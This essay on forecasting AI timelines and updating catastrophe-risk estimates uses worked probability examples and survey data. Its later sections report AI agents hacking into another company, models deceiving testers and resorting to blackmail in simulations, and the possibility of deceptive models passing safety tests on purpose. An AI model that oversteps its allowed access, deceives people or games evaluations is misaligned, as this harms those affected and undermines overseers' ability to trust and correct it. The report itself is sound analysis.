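In that example the forecaster widened the distribution without moving its median. Someone who has just had a surprise may be tempted to shift every date earlier instead. The two responses can look the same in the near term, as the next table shows for a forecaster who started with a median 12 years away and an 80% range of 6 to 24 years. (The distribution is a bell curve in the logarithm of the waiting time.)

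| Forecast | Median | 80% range | Arrival within 3 years | Arrival after 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 years | 6 to 24 years | 0.5% | 10% |
| Shifted | 6 years | 3 to 12 years | 10% | 0.5% |
| Widened | 12 years | 3 to 48 years | 10% | 26% |

Shifting the forecast earlier and widening it both make arrival within three years about 20 times as likely. But the shift almost rules out a wait of more than 24 years, and widening makes such a wait much more likely than before. Evidence that progress has sped up supports a shift, while discovering that you don't understand what drives progress supports widening, because the causes you missed could speed progress up or slow it down.

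Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that most people need to widen their range of timelines more than they need to move their median. Well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must think their peers are very unlikely to have a clearer view than their own, but between equals that should be true about half the time. Many of those peers also have wide ranges. In the leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval covered at least 50 years.

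He suggests that a reader could reasonably average the distributions that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, published in 2023. By the time he wrote, Kokotajlo's had moved later and Erdil's earlier. There would have been a better argument for shifting timelines earlier if everyone had moved that way. In a survey of AI researchers, timelines did become about 30% shorter between 2022 and 2023, but individual answers remained extremely far apart. A forecaster can reasonably shift their distribution earlier and still keep it wide.

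Wider ranges give less guidance, and a range that covers everything is no help. Forecasters can check the width of their ranges with forecasts for the next year or two. About one outcome in five should fall outside an 80% range. If almost none do, the ranges are too wide. If nearly all the misses come from progress being faster than forecast, widening the ranges won't be enough to fix the forecast.

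People who agree that the range of possible timelines is wide can still disagree about what to do. Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and he gives about a 1 in 5 chance that AI will transform the world sooner than that. He therefore no longer thinks it is too late to write one. A commenter on Forethought's essay accepts the wide range but thinks most people should concentrate on short timelines.

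### AI research on AI

AI that speeds up AI research is the most discussed possible cause of the next trend break. Because this cause has been named, a forecaster can estimate its effect separately and leave it out of the allowance for unnamed causes.

A more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms, the better algorithms make the next AI more capable, and that AI helps them further. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop would keep accelerating progress by itself, without more researchers or computing power. The condition is

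return to research effort × extra effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1.

They set the first term at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. They put the third at 6.5, measuring capability on the ECI. The second must therefore be at least 1/6.5, so each extra ECI point must make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

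They estimate that the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a 9% gain compounded over 16 points is about a fourfold gain.

Such a loop has about 56% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. On these figures, if a company permanently raised its research effort by 1% for a reason outside the loop, algorithmic efficiency would eventually rise by about 2.3% instead of 1%.

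The comparison between 9% and 15% is fragile. The fourfold figure is the staff's impression, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. It also covers only the human part of research. If that part is a third of the total, roughly its share of the cost of training models in one estimate they cite, the gain falls to 3% per point. But averaging over 16 points would hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, above the 15% threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one estimate has it, instead of threefold, the threshold drops to about 7%, although faster growth in research effort would raise it again.

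Two researchers who co-wrote the paper said in a note for METR (2026) that the link from capability to algorithmic progress is the least certain part of the model, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose two parts of an algorithm each use half its compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient makes the whole algorithm about 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to it can't take the total past 2. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) similarly compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. The Decoder reports that when METR tried six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from an already highly improved version, the models made only small contributions.

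Computing power may be the tightest limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's research staff grew from tens to thousands without radically speeding up the company's progress, so suddenly adding many AI researchers might not do so either. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from four AI companies to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

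Researchers at AI companies now use AI far more than they did at the start of 2026. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Anthropic's staff were each producing eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. But when Anthropic compared Claude Mythos's suggestions with its researchers' decisions, Mythos had the better idea for only 20% of the decisions the researchers thought they had made well, compared with 64% of those they already regarded as mistakes.

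So far this help hasn't clearly produced a sustained doubling of the pace. Anthropic's internal index seemed to return to its old rate after the Mythos jump, while METR's November finding suggests otherwise. Both could be right, because METR measured well-defined tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think AI research could speed up on work a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, well before it speeds up on broader work. A forecaster whose milestone depends on broader work should shorten their timeline by less.

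Forecasters were divided about this loop before most of the recent evidence came in. In METR's pilot survey of August 2025, participants estimated the chance that the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple in speed before 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. With only 18 participants these numbers are rough, but they suggest that the two groups would disagree much less if AI succeeded on such projects.

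Suppose a forecaster now gives research feedback a 20% chance of causing a lasting speed-up within three years. If they think METR's November finding is an early sign of it, they should remove that finding from their count of unnamed breaks. That leaves one break in four years, and a 44% chance of another from a different cause. If the two speed-ups are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.56 × 0.80, or 55%. Leaving the November finding in the count would give 66%, and the extra 11 points would come from counting that finding twice.

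## How far shorter timelines should raise risk estimates

A forecaster who now expects advanced AI sooner can calculate how much to raise their risk estimate, and the increase is often smaller than people assume. Someone who doubles their estimate of the probability of advanced AI by 2040 should roughly double their estimate of the risk by 2040. A much larger increase needs another reason, such as evidence that AI is more dangerous than they thought.

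### Adding up risk by arrival date

The first section multiplied one chance of arrival by one conditional risk. A fuller version treats each arrival year separately and adds up the results:

P(catastrophe by 2040) = sum, over every year t up to 2040, of P(AI arrives in t) × P(catastrophe by 2040, given arrival in t).

A shorter timeline can raise this total in two ways. Advanced AI becomes more likely to arrive before the deadline at all. It also becomes more likely to arrive in the earlier years of the period, when people have had less time to prepare, and that may raise the conditional risk. (AI that arrives early also has longer to cause a catastrophe before the deadline. The examples below leave this out by assuming that any catastrophe would follow soon after arrival.)

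In the first section's example, a 50% chance of arrival by 2040 and a 10% conditional risk gave an overall risk of 5%. If the conditional risk stays at 10% regardless of the arrival date, raising the chance of arrival to 80% raises the overall risk to 8%, and the overall risk can't exceed 10% even if arrival is certain.

The starting chance of arrival therefore limits how much a shorter timeline can raise a risk estimate. The estimate can at most double if that chance was 50%, rise by a quarter if it was 80%, and grow 20-fold if it was 5%. The same change in timeline affects estimates with different deadlines very differently, as the next table shows for a forecaster who keeps the conditional risk at 10%.

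| Deadline | Chance of arrival, before and after | Risk, before and after | Growth in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10%, then 30% | 1%, then 3% | 3 times |
| 2040 | 50%, then 80% | 5%, then 8% | 1.6 times |
| 2060 | 80%, then 92% | 8%, then 9.2% | 1.15 times |
| 2100 | 92%, then 96% | 9.2%, then 9.6% | 1.04 times |

Shorter timelines can make people much more worried about the next few years without changing their view of how dangerous AI is. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano, who had already seen faster progress than he expected in 2021, said in September that he now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". Faster progress could explain most of a change like that. It couldn't explain a similar change in someone's estimate for the whole century, unless they had doubted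 that advanced AI would arrive this century.

Published risk estimates rarely separate the chance that advanced AI arrives from the conditional risk, meaning the risk if it does arrive. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His estimate implies a conditional risk above 12.5% if he gives advanced AI an 80% chance of arriving in that time, or above 20% if he gives it a 50% chance. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, and anyone with that timeline would need to put the conditional risk above 50% to agree with Hubinger.

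The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also said that a 10% risk within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He and Hubinger could agree on the total risk but disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. If so, news about the speed of progress should move their estimates by different amounts.

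### When the conditional risk depends on the date

Now suppose the conditional risk is 15% if advanced AI arrives before 2030 and 8% if it arrives later. As before, the forecaster raises their probability of arrival by 2040 from 50% to 80%.

| Timeline | Arrival before 2030 | Arrival from 2030 to 2040 | Risk by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% × 15% = 1.5% | 40% × 8% = 3.2% | 4.7% |
| New | 30% × 15% = 4.5% | 50% × 8% = 4% | 8.5% |

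The risk rises by 3.8 points, compared with 3 points when the conditional risk was 10% throughout. The greater chance of arrival by 2040 accounts for 2.8 of those points, since it would have raised the total to 7.5% if the average conditional risk had stayed at the old timeline's 9.4%. The remaining point comes from the shift towards more dangerous years. The maximum possible risk is also higher, at 15%, but the forecaster would reach it only if they became certain of arrival before 2030.

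Some people think early arrival would be safer. If the conditional risk is 8% before 2030 and 15% afterwards, the overall risk still rises by about 3 points, from 6.8% to 9.9%, because the greater chance of arrival before the deadline outweighs the shift toward earlier, safer years. With a deadline of 2040, a forecaster can therefore estimate roughly how much to revise without settling whether early arrival is more dangerous.

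Whether early arrival is more dangerous than late arrival matters far more when the risk estimate has no deadline. If advanced AI is certain to arrive eventually, a shorter timeline makes it earlier but not more likely. Suppose 20 percentage points of probability move from after 2030 to before it. If the risk is 15% for early arrival and 8% for late arrival, the total risk rises by 20% × (15% − 8%), or 1.4 points. If those two risks are swapped, it falls by 1.4 points.

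### Whether early arrival is more dangerous

Most of the argument that shorter timelines raise risk is about having less time to make AI safe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argues that companies are moving rapidly towards AI that can improve itself while safety research falls behind. Hubinger agrees that researchers don't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and aren't clearly on track to have one, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. He says that today's models carry little risk, but worries that much more capable systems will arrive before researchers have a plan.

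If AI arrives a few years early, safety research could lose a larger share of its output than of its time, because a growing field does most of its work late. Suppose the amount of safety research done each year doubles every two years. If AI arrives after eight years instead of ten, the field loses a fifth of its time but about half of its research. The loss would be smaller if researchers worked faster when they saw AI coming, or if AI did much of the safety research itself.

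Governments need time as well. According to the International Business Times, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has pointed out that governments had decades to respond to climate change but may not have decades to respond to AI. Laws and international agreements are hard to speed up by hiring more people, so a short timeline may harm them more than it harms research.

Some evidence suggests that preparation would help. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe within five years. They thought 18 of the risks had more than a 10% chance of doing so if everyone carried on as usual. With cost-effective countermeasures, only five did, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But the experts counted a loss of more than $100 billion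 as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than human extinction. The study also compared acting with not acting, and governments might not act even if they had ten more years.

One argument that AGI would be safer if it arrived early is that companies would have less spare computing power. OpenAI made this argument in its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which said that many people at the company thought short timelines with gradual progress were the safest combination. Suppose researchers are missing one idea needed for AGI. If they find it in 2027, companies will have just enough chips to run a limited number of copies. If they find it in 2030, and the supply of computing power has tripled every year, companies will have 27 times as much. They could then run 27 times as many copies, or quickly train a much more capable system, and society would have less time to react to each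 step.

This argument depends on why AGI would be late. Chips pile up if researchers still lack a key idea, but if AGI is late because companies can't get enough chips, there is no spare supply to cause a jump.

Progress is less likely to be gradual if AI arrives early because it sped up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. They also cite Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's forecast of a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. Forecasters who shortened their timelines because of such evidence should give the argument from spare computing power little weight, because the same evidence makes a sudden jump more likely.

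Another possible advantage of shorter timelines is that researchers would be dealing with more familiar systems. AI that arrives in the next few years will probably resemble current models, which researchers have studied closely, whereas AI that arrives in 2045 might use methods nobody has tested. In Anthropic's experiments, for example, current models deceived people in stress tests and resorted to blackmail in simulated settings. But Hubinger, whose team studies such behaviour, doesn't think researchers yet know how to prevent it in superintelligence.

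AI researchers disagree about the best pace of AI development. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked them which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a much slower pace had grown from 5% to 9%. These answers are only a rough guide to what researchers think about conditional risk, because someone might want faster progress for better medicine while believing it is more dangerous.

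The case that early arrival is more dangerous looks stronger, at least for dates within the next few years, because safety research is needed however AI arrives, while the argument about spare computing power holds only if AI is late for a particular reason. But these arguments don't support a precise figure. A forecaster who puts the conditional risk at 15% before 2030 and 8% afterwards implies that a few years of preparation would remove nearly half the danger, and should be able to say what people would do in those years to reduce the risk.

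### Evidence about how models behave

How AI systems behave is evidence about conditional risk, however fast progress is. If models reliably do what people intend, advanced AI looks safer whether it comes in 2028 or 2048.

The forecaster with a 10% conditional risk has odds of 1 to 9. Suppose new tests find models behaving badly, and this result is twice as likely in worlds where advanced AI would cause a catastrophe as in worlds where it wouldn't. The odds become 2 to 9, which is a conditional risk of 18%. With a 50% chance of arrival by 2040, the overall risk rises from 5% to 9%, although the timeline hasn't changed. With an 80% chance of arrival, the overall risk is 14.5%, well above the 10% maximum before the tests.

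Reassuring tests of the same strength would lower the conditional risk to about 5%. Even if the chance of arrival had risen from 50% to 80%, the overall risk would be 4.2%, lower than at the start. A forecaster can therefore expect AI much sooner and still become less worried overall.

Incidents are harder to interpret than tests because they combine two kinds of evidence. In the summer of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. Their ability to do this is evidence about AI capabilities, which a forecaster may have already counted from benchmark results. The hack is also evidence about conditional risk, because the agents were willing to do it. But a less capable model might have had the same tendency and been unable to act on it, so some of these incidents would appear only as models improved.

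How much an incident should change the conditional risk depends on how likely it would also have been in a world where things go well. Suppose a forecaster thinks an incident like this had a 90% chance of happening if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 70% chance if companies will find and fix such faults in time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so the incident raises a conditional risk of 10% to only 12.5%. Whether companies then fix the fault could be stronger evidence than the incident itself.

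### Carlsmith's 5%

In Carlsmith's estimate, for example, the conditional risk was wrong from the start. In a report on AI risk, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced, goal-directed AI by then at 65%. Dividing 5% by 65% gives a conditional risk of about 8%, so his estimates implied about a 92% chance that things would be fine if such systems did arrive.

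Carlsmith soon realised that he didn't believe this. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more than 8% worried. He then more than doubled his estimate of the overall risk. If he still gave arrival a 65% chance, his new conditional risk must have been above 15%. He needed no news about AI to make this correction, because he could find the problem by dividing one of his published numbers by the other.

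Anyone with a risk estimate and a timeline can do the same division, and it may lead them to lower their estimate. Someone who puts the risk by 2040 at 20%, and the chance of advanced AI by then at only 25%, is implying that the risk is 80% if advanced AI does arrive by then. If that seems too high when they consider it directly, they should either lower the 20% or admit that they expect AI sooner than they have said.

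Carlsmith also describes how a bad conditional estimate could cost someone money. In his GPT-6 example, the forecaster's credence in catastrophe was 42%, and would rise to 50% if the model proved "scary smart". Now suppose someone guesses in advance that a scary smart GPT-6 would take them to only 20%. They agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if there is an AI catastrophe, with the deal taking effect only if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. They think the ticket would be worth $20. When the model arrives and alarms them, they value it at $50 and have to let it go for $30. (A ticket that pays out after a catastrophe has obvious practical problems, which Carlsmith sets aside.)

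A shorter timeline can explain a rise in someone's risk estimate from 10% to 50% only if they had thought AI unlikely to arrive by the deadline. They would have needed to put the chance of arrival at 20% or less, and the risk if it did arrive at 50% or more.

### What AI researchers did

AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016, asking when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. In later surveys, AI Impacts also asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

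| Survey | 50% date | Median risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

The first two dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2024 results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, are taken from Portfolio, which gives 2059 as the 2022 survey's forecast. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast moved 13 years earlier and the median risk estimate did not change. Between 2023 and 2024, the forecast moved only five years earlier, but the median risk estimate doubled.

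Keeping the risk at 5% in 2023 wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the main extinction question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), has no deadline. A researcher who had always expected such machines to arrive eventually had no reason to raise their answer when the date moved from 2060 to 2047, unless they thought earlier arrival was more dangerous. If AI Impacts had asked about the risk by 2050, the same researcher should have raised their answer.

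Opinion also changed less in 2024 than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents change their answers. Across the three versions of the extinction question combined, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave a risk of at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had answered 5% instead of 10% or more, the median would have been below 10%. The mean answer to the main question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

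The surveys can't show how any one researcher revised their estimates, because AI Impacts invited a new sample each time. In 2023 it also began inviting researchers from six publication venues instead of two, as its *FAQ* on methods explains. For the 2024 survey it sent 19,874 invitations and received 1,580 usable responses, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because they now publish less. The answers were published 21 months after they were collected, so they don't cover researchers' reactions to the surprises of 2026.

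The wording of the question about dates also has a large effect. In the 2024 survey, researchers asked when every occupation could be automated gave a 50% date of 2098, 56 years later than those asked about every task. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports a combined forecast of 29 years from people asked for the year when they would reach a given probability, and 46 years from those asked for probabilities at given years. That 17-year gap is larger than the whole shift between 2022 and 2023. Differences in wording can't have caused the shift, because AI Impacts asked mostly identical questions in both years, but they make any single date a weak basis for calculating risk.

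Critics have also objected that asking researchers about extinction in this way encourages the idea that AI is an existential threat, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. If so, every survey's risk figures may be too high, but a constant bias wouldn't produce a change between surveys.

Estimates of the danger differ by far more than a change of timeline could produce. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* notes that in the 2024 survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. A person who thinks AI has an even chance of arriving by the deadline can at most double their risk estimate by becoming certain that it will, and doubling 1% gives only 2%, far below 25%. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about how dangerous advanced AI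 is, especially when the question has no deadline.

A much more useful survey would ask the same people every year how likely AI is to arrive by each of several dates, and how great the risk would be if it arrived at each date. Researchers could then see whether respondents raise their risk estimates because they expect AI sooner, because they think early arrival is more dangerous, or because they now think AI is more dangerous whenever it arrives.

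### What a good capability forecast says about risk

People who expected fast progress deserve some trust on timelines, but less on conditional risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between accuracy and views on existential risk in its 2022 tournament. The questions it could score covered topics such as benchmarks and hydrogen prices, and none tested whether advanced AI would be safe. A good record on them is evidence of general forecasting skill, but the lack of a link gives no reason to favour high or low estimates of AI risk.

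The superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks doesn't refute their low risk estimates. Suppose someone in the tournament put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.4% and the chance of advanced AI arriving by then at 70%. That implies a risk of about 0.6% if advanced AI arrives. If badly underestimating AI's progress in mathematics made them certain that it will arrive this century, their overall estimate would rise only to about 0.6%. To reach 10%, they would also have to change their mind about what advanced AI would do once it exists.

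## Updating only on bad news

Suppose a forecaster sees ten pieces of news that make an AI catastrophe look more likely, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and ten that make it look less likely, each with a ratio of 1/2. The two sets cancel out, so a forecaster who starts at 20% should stay at 20%. But if the forecaster gives the good news only half its proper weight, the estimate will rise to 89%.

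The weight applies to the logarithm of the odds, so a good piece of news divides the odds by 2 at full weight and by the square root of 2, or about 1.4, at half weight. The ten bad pieces multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. The ten good ones should divide them by 1,024, but at half weight they divide them by only 32. The odds therefore rise from 1:4 to 8:1. Much smaller biases also add up.

| Weight given to good news | Credence after ten bad and ten good pieces |
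|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 90% | 33% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 0% | 99.6% |

A forecaster who updates too little on good news may not notice, because each revision looks reasonable on its own. For example, good news that should lower their risk estimate from 20% to 11% might lower it only to 15%.

More news doesn't correct the error. If no catastrophe is coming, these likelihood ratios imply that good news will arrive twice as often as bad. After 20 pieces of good news and ten of bad, a forecaster who gives both kinds full weight would go from 20% to about 0.02%. One who gives good news half weight would still be at 20%.

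### How good news goes missing

Good news about AI risk is often something that didn't happen, and nobody announces that a month has passed without a new model. Suppose a striking release has a 30% chance of coming in any month if progress is on a fast trend, and a 15% chance if it's on a slow one. Each release doubles the odds of the fast trend, and each quiet month multiplies them by 70/85, or about 0.82. After a year with two releases and ten quiet months, a forecaster who began with a 50% probability of the fast trend should be at 36%. One who updated only on the releases would be at 80%. Missed deadlines, such as Ford's for its driverless car, are also easy to overlook.

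A forecaster can also find every outcome alarming, by taking fast progress as a sign that dangerous AI is close and slow progress as a sign that spare computing power is building up for a sudden jump. Each argument may be sound, but by conservation of expected evidence, if fast progress would raise a risk estimate, slow progress has to lower it. A forecaster who accepts both arguments needs to work out which effect is larger.

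Some people make the same mistake with safety tests. They are alarmed when a model fails a test but unmoved when it passes, because a deceptive model might pass on purpose. But if a dangerous model is exactly as likely to pass as a safe one, it is also exactly as likely to fail, so neither result is evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

Failures can still justify a larger update than passes if they are rare. Suppose a dangerous model passes 90% of the time and a safe one 95%. If a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, a failure raises it to 18%, while a pass lowers it only to 9.5%. This isn't bias, because passes are about 17 times as common as failures, so the small decreases offset the larger increases on average. Forecasters give good news too little weight when they update on it less than its likelihood ratio justifies, which has to be judged case by case.

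In 2018 Carlsmith overheard someone who was worried about AI say, speaking loosely, that evidence could make him more worried but only theoretical arguments could reassure him. Discounting reassuring evidence can be reasonable, since some dangers give little warning and things may look fine until shortly before they go badly wrong. But someone who believes this should expect current models' behavior to be weak evidence either way, and so shouldn't become much more worried when a model misbehaves.

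People also react to events they had already expected. In April 2023 Carlsmith saw a paper describing a simulated town where 25 AI agents held a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to think that he was living in a simulation. Yet a friend had told him months earlier that such agents were coming, and he hadn't doubted it. An event he had expected so confidently could justify only a small change in his beliefs.

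### Dismissing every advance

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, then sees ten advances and ten disappointments of equal strength. If they count each advance half as much as each disappointment, their estimate will fall below 1%.

In a review of how opinion changed during 2025, 80,000 Hours (2026) describes a story circulating among journalists and academics that GPT-5 had failed, progress had more or less stopped, AI was useless at work, and AI companies might soon go bankrupt. People who believed it counted the disappointment over GPT-5 but not the model's on-trend ECI score.

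Sceptics could also count only the bad news about costs. In late 2024 OpenAI did well on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but had been hard for AI, by spending about $4,500 on each question. A sceptic could reasonably say that AI this expensive would have little practical use. A year later OpenAI matched the result for $11 a question, and anyone who had counted the first price as evidence against AI should have counted the second as evidence for it.

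Discounting an advance is sometimes reasonable, because a task can turn out to need less general ability than people thought, as in the usual example of chess. But a sceptic who decides this after every success, and never beforehand, is no longer learning from the results. If the sceptic would have taken failure at a task as evidence that AI is limited, they have to take success as evidence that it isn't.

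### Dramatic events

The blogger Scott Alexander argues that dramatic events should usually change our beliefs very little, and one of his examples is whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a laboratory leak causing a pandemic is equally likely to be 33% or 10% per decade, which makes their overall estimate 21.5%. Proof that COVID-19 came from a leak would raise it to about 28%, and a decade without such a leak would lower it to about 20%. Anyone who would ban the riskiest research at 28% should probably ban it at 20% too, so the origin of one pandemic shouldn't decide the policy.

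Alexander advises people to estimate in advance how often such events will happen and to prepare accordingly. When one happens roughly when expected, they should deal with its consequences and otherwise keep to the plan. People who draw the strongest possible lesson from each event tend to swing between opposite mistakes. For example, Alexander belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. After the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, its members learned to challenge a suspect chief executive early, even without proof. They learned to wait for proof after OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive.

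The main objection to his advice is that it assumes people already have a considered estimate. Most people had never thought about how often laboratories leak, so they had no good reason to stay close to their vague impression. A dramatic event gives them a reason to work out an estimate for the first time, and that estimate could be far from their earlier impression.

Critics also doubt that the rate of such events stays the same. A successful terrorist attack may encourage others to copy it, or it may make the next one harder, as when airline passengers stopped cooperating with hijackers after 2001. Investigators examine a disaster far more closely than an ordinary week, so people may learn a lot from the details even if the event was no surprise. Alexander accepts some of this and agrees that a large revision is right when an event exposes a flaw in the model behind the estimate, or when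 the event was almost impossible under that model.

The AI security incidents of summer 2026, such as the hack by OpenAI's agents, are a good test of both positions. Suppose the chance of a serious break-in by AI agents in any year is 80% if companies control their agents poorly and 5% if they control them well. After a break-in, a forecaster who was already 90% sure that control was poor would raise their estimate for the following year from 73% to 79%. A forecaster who was only 5% sure would raise theirs from 9% to 39%. Only the first forecaster can more or less follow Alexander's advice.

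If the second forecaster's 5% was just a guess, they should also reconsider it instead of treating it as a fixed starting point. Both estimates are about further break-ins. The risk of catastrophe has to be estimated separately, and a break-in may justify raising it by much less.

A forecaster who counts the incidents as bad news also has to count any good news, such as companies containing the agents quickly, publishing what had happened, or stopping training until they had better safeguards. Good news also includes all the times agents stayed within their limits, which nobody reports. If companies run ten times as many agents and each is half as likely to break out, there will be five times as many incidents even though each agent is safer.

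### Experiments on good and bad news

Psychologists have mostly found that people give too little weight to bad news, at least about their own lives. For *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011), Sharot, Korn and Dolan asked 19 people to estimate their chances of experiencing 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate they showed the participant how common the event was among similar people, and in a second session they asked for all 80 estimates again. An average cancer risk of 30% was good news for someone who had estimated their own risk at 40% and bad news for someone who had estimated 10%.

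Fifteen of the 19 participants revised their estimates more after good news than after bad. The size of each revision also followed the size of the original error more closely after good news. The slope was 0.72 for good news and 0.33 for bad, and it was larger for good news in every participant. Poor memory couldn't explain the difference, because participants remembered both kinds of figure equally well.

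*A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016), by Punit Shah and colleagues, argues that this pattern is a statistical artefact. Its simulations show how hard it is to test for optimistic updating, and it reports five experiments that found none. One difficulty is telling good news from bad. Suppose a healthy man thinks the average risk of a disease is 40% and his own is 10%, then learns that the average is 30%. The 2011 method counts this as bad news because 30% is higher than his 10%. But the disease is rarer than he thought, so if he still thinks he is healthier than average to the same degree, he should lower his own estimate to about 7%. The method would record that correct revision as a failure to learn from bad news.

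If the pattern is an artefact, people should look pessimistic when they judge their chances of rare good events. According to Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?*, Shah and colleagues found that they do.

Defenders of the original finding replied that *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) had confirmed it in three further tests, for both happy and unhappy events. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* compared people's revisions with those of a simulated Bayesian and found the bias only in the people. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* also used a Bayesian standard, but its results suggested that people generally revise too little. The two sides have also disagreed about whether the pattern appears for neutral events, where wishful thinking couldn't cause it. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports a failed attempt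 to replicate an experiment that had found it.

An AI catastrophe would be both a personal and a shared risk, so it matters whether the effect extends to shared dangers. *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014) found that people also revised their estimates of risks to the population unevenly, but that their earlier beliefs could account for this. Only the bias about their own risks remained after accounting for those beliefs. The experiments therefore don't clearly predict how people will respond to news about an AI catastrophe. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* has since adapted the task to a shared danger. Participants judged 20 possible harms from climate change before and after seeing scientific projections, and those who favoured good news later did less for the environment.

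Feeling threatened seems to change how people treat bad news. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018) told 19 people that they would soon have to give a speech on a surprise topic while a panel judged them. Another 16 expected only to write a short essay that nobody would judge. Both groups then estimated their risk of 40 misfortunes that had nothing to do with speeches. The essay group learned more from good news than from bad, as in the earlier work. The threatened group learned about equally from both, because they made more use of bad news than the essay group did and no less use of good news.

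The researchers found a similar pattern in 28 Colorado firefighters who did the task while on duty. Those who felt more anxious took in more of the bad news. Both groups were small, and something else could have affected both the firefighters' anxiety and their answers. But *Large environmental changes reduce valence-dependent belief updating* also found that the preference for good news weakens when circumstances change sharply.

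None of these experiments found people who updated only on bad news. Threat made people weigh good and bad news more equally but did not reverse the bias. A forecaster who has worried about AI for years may differ from someone waiting an hour to give a speech, but that is a guess. It's also unclear what counts as good news for a forecaster. Someone who has publicly predicted short timelines may find evidence of fast progress frightening and still be pleased to have been right. If people learn more readily from news they welcome, this forecaster could give that evidence too much weight for the same reason that others underestimate their risk of cancer.

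### Forecasters who changed direction

Some prominent forecasters have moved their timelines both ways. When Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published AI 2027 in 2025, they expected superhuman coding about a year and a half later than in their story. According to 80,000 Hours, they later pushed their forecasts back another one to two years because their first model had left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

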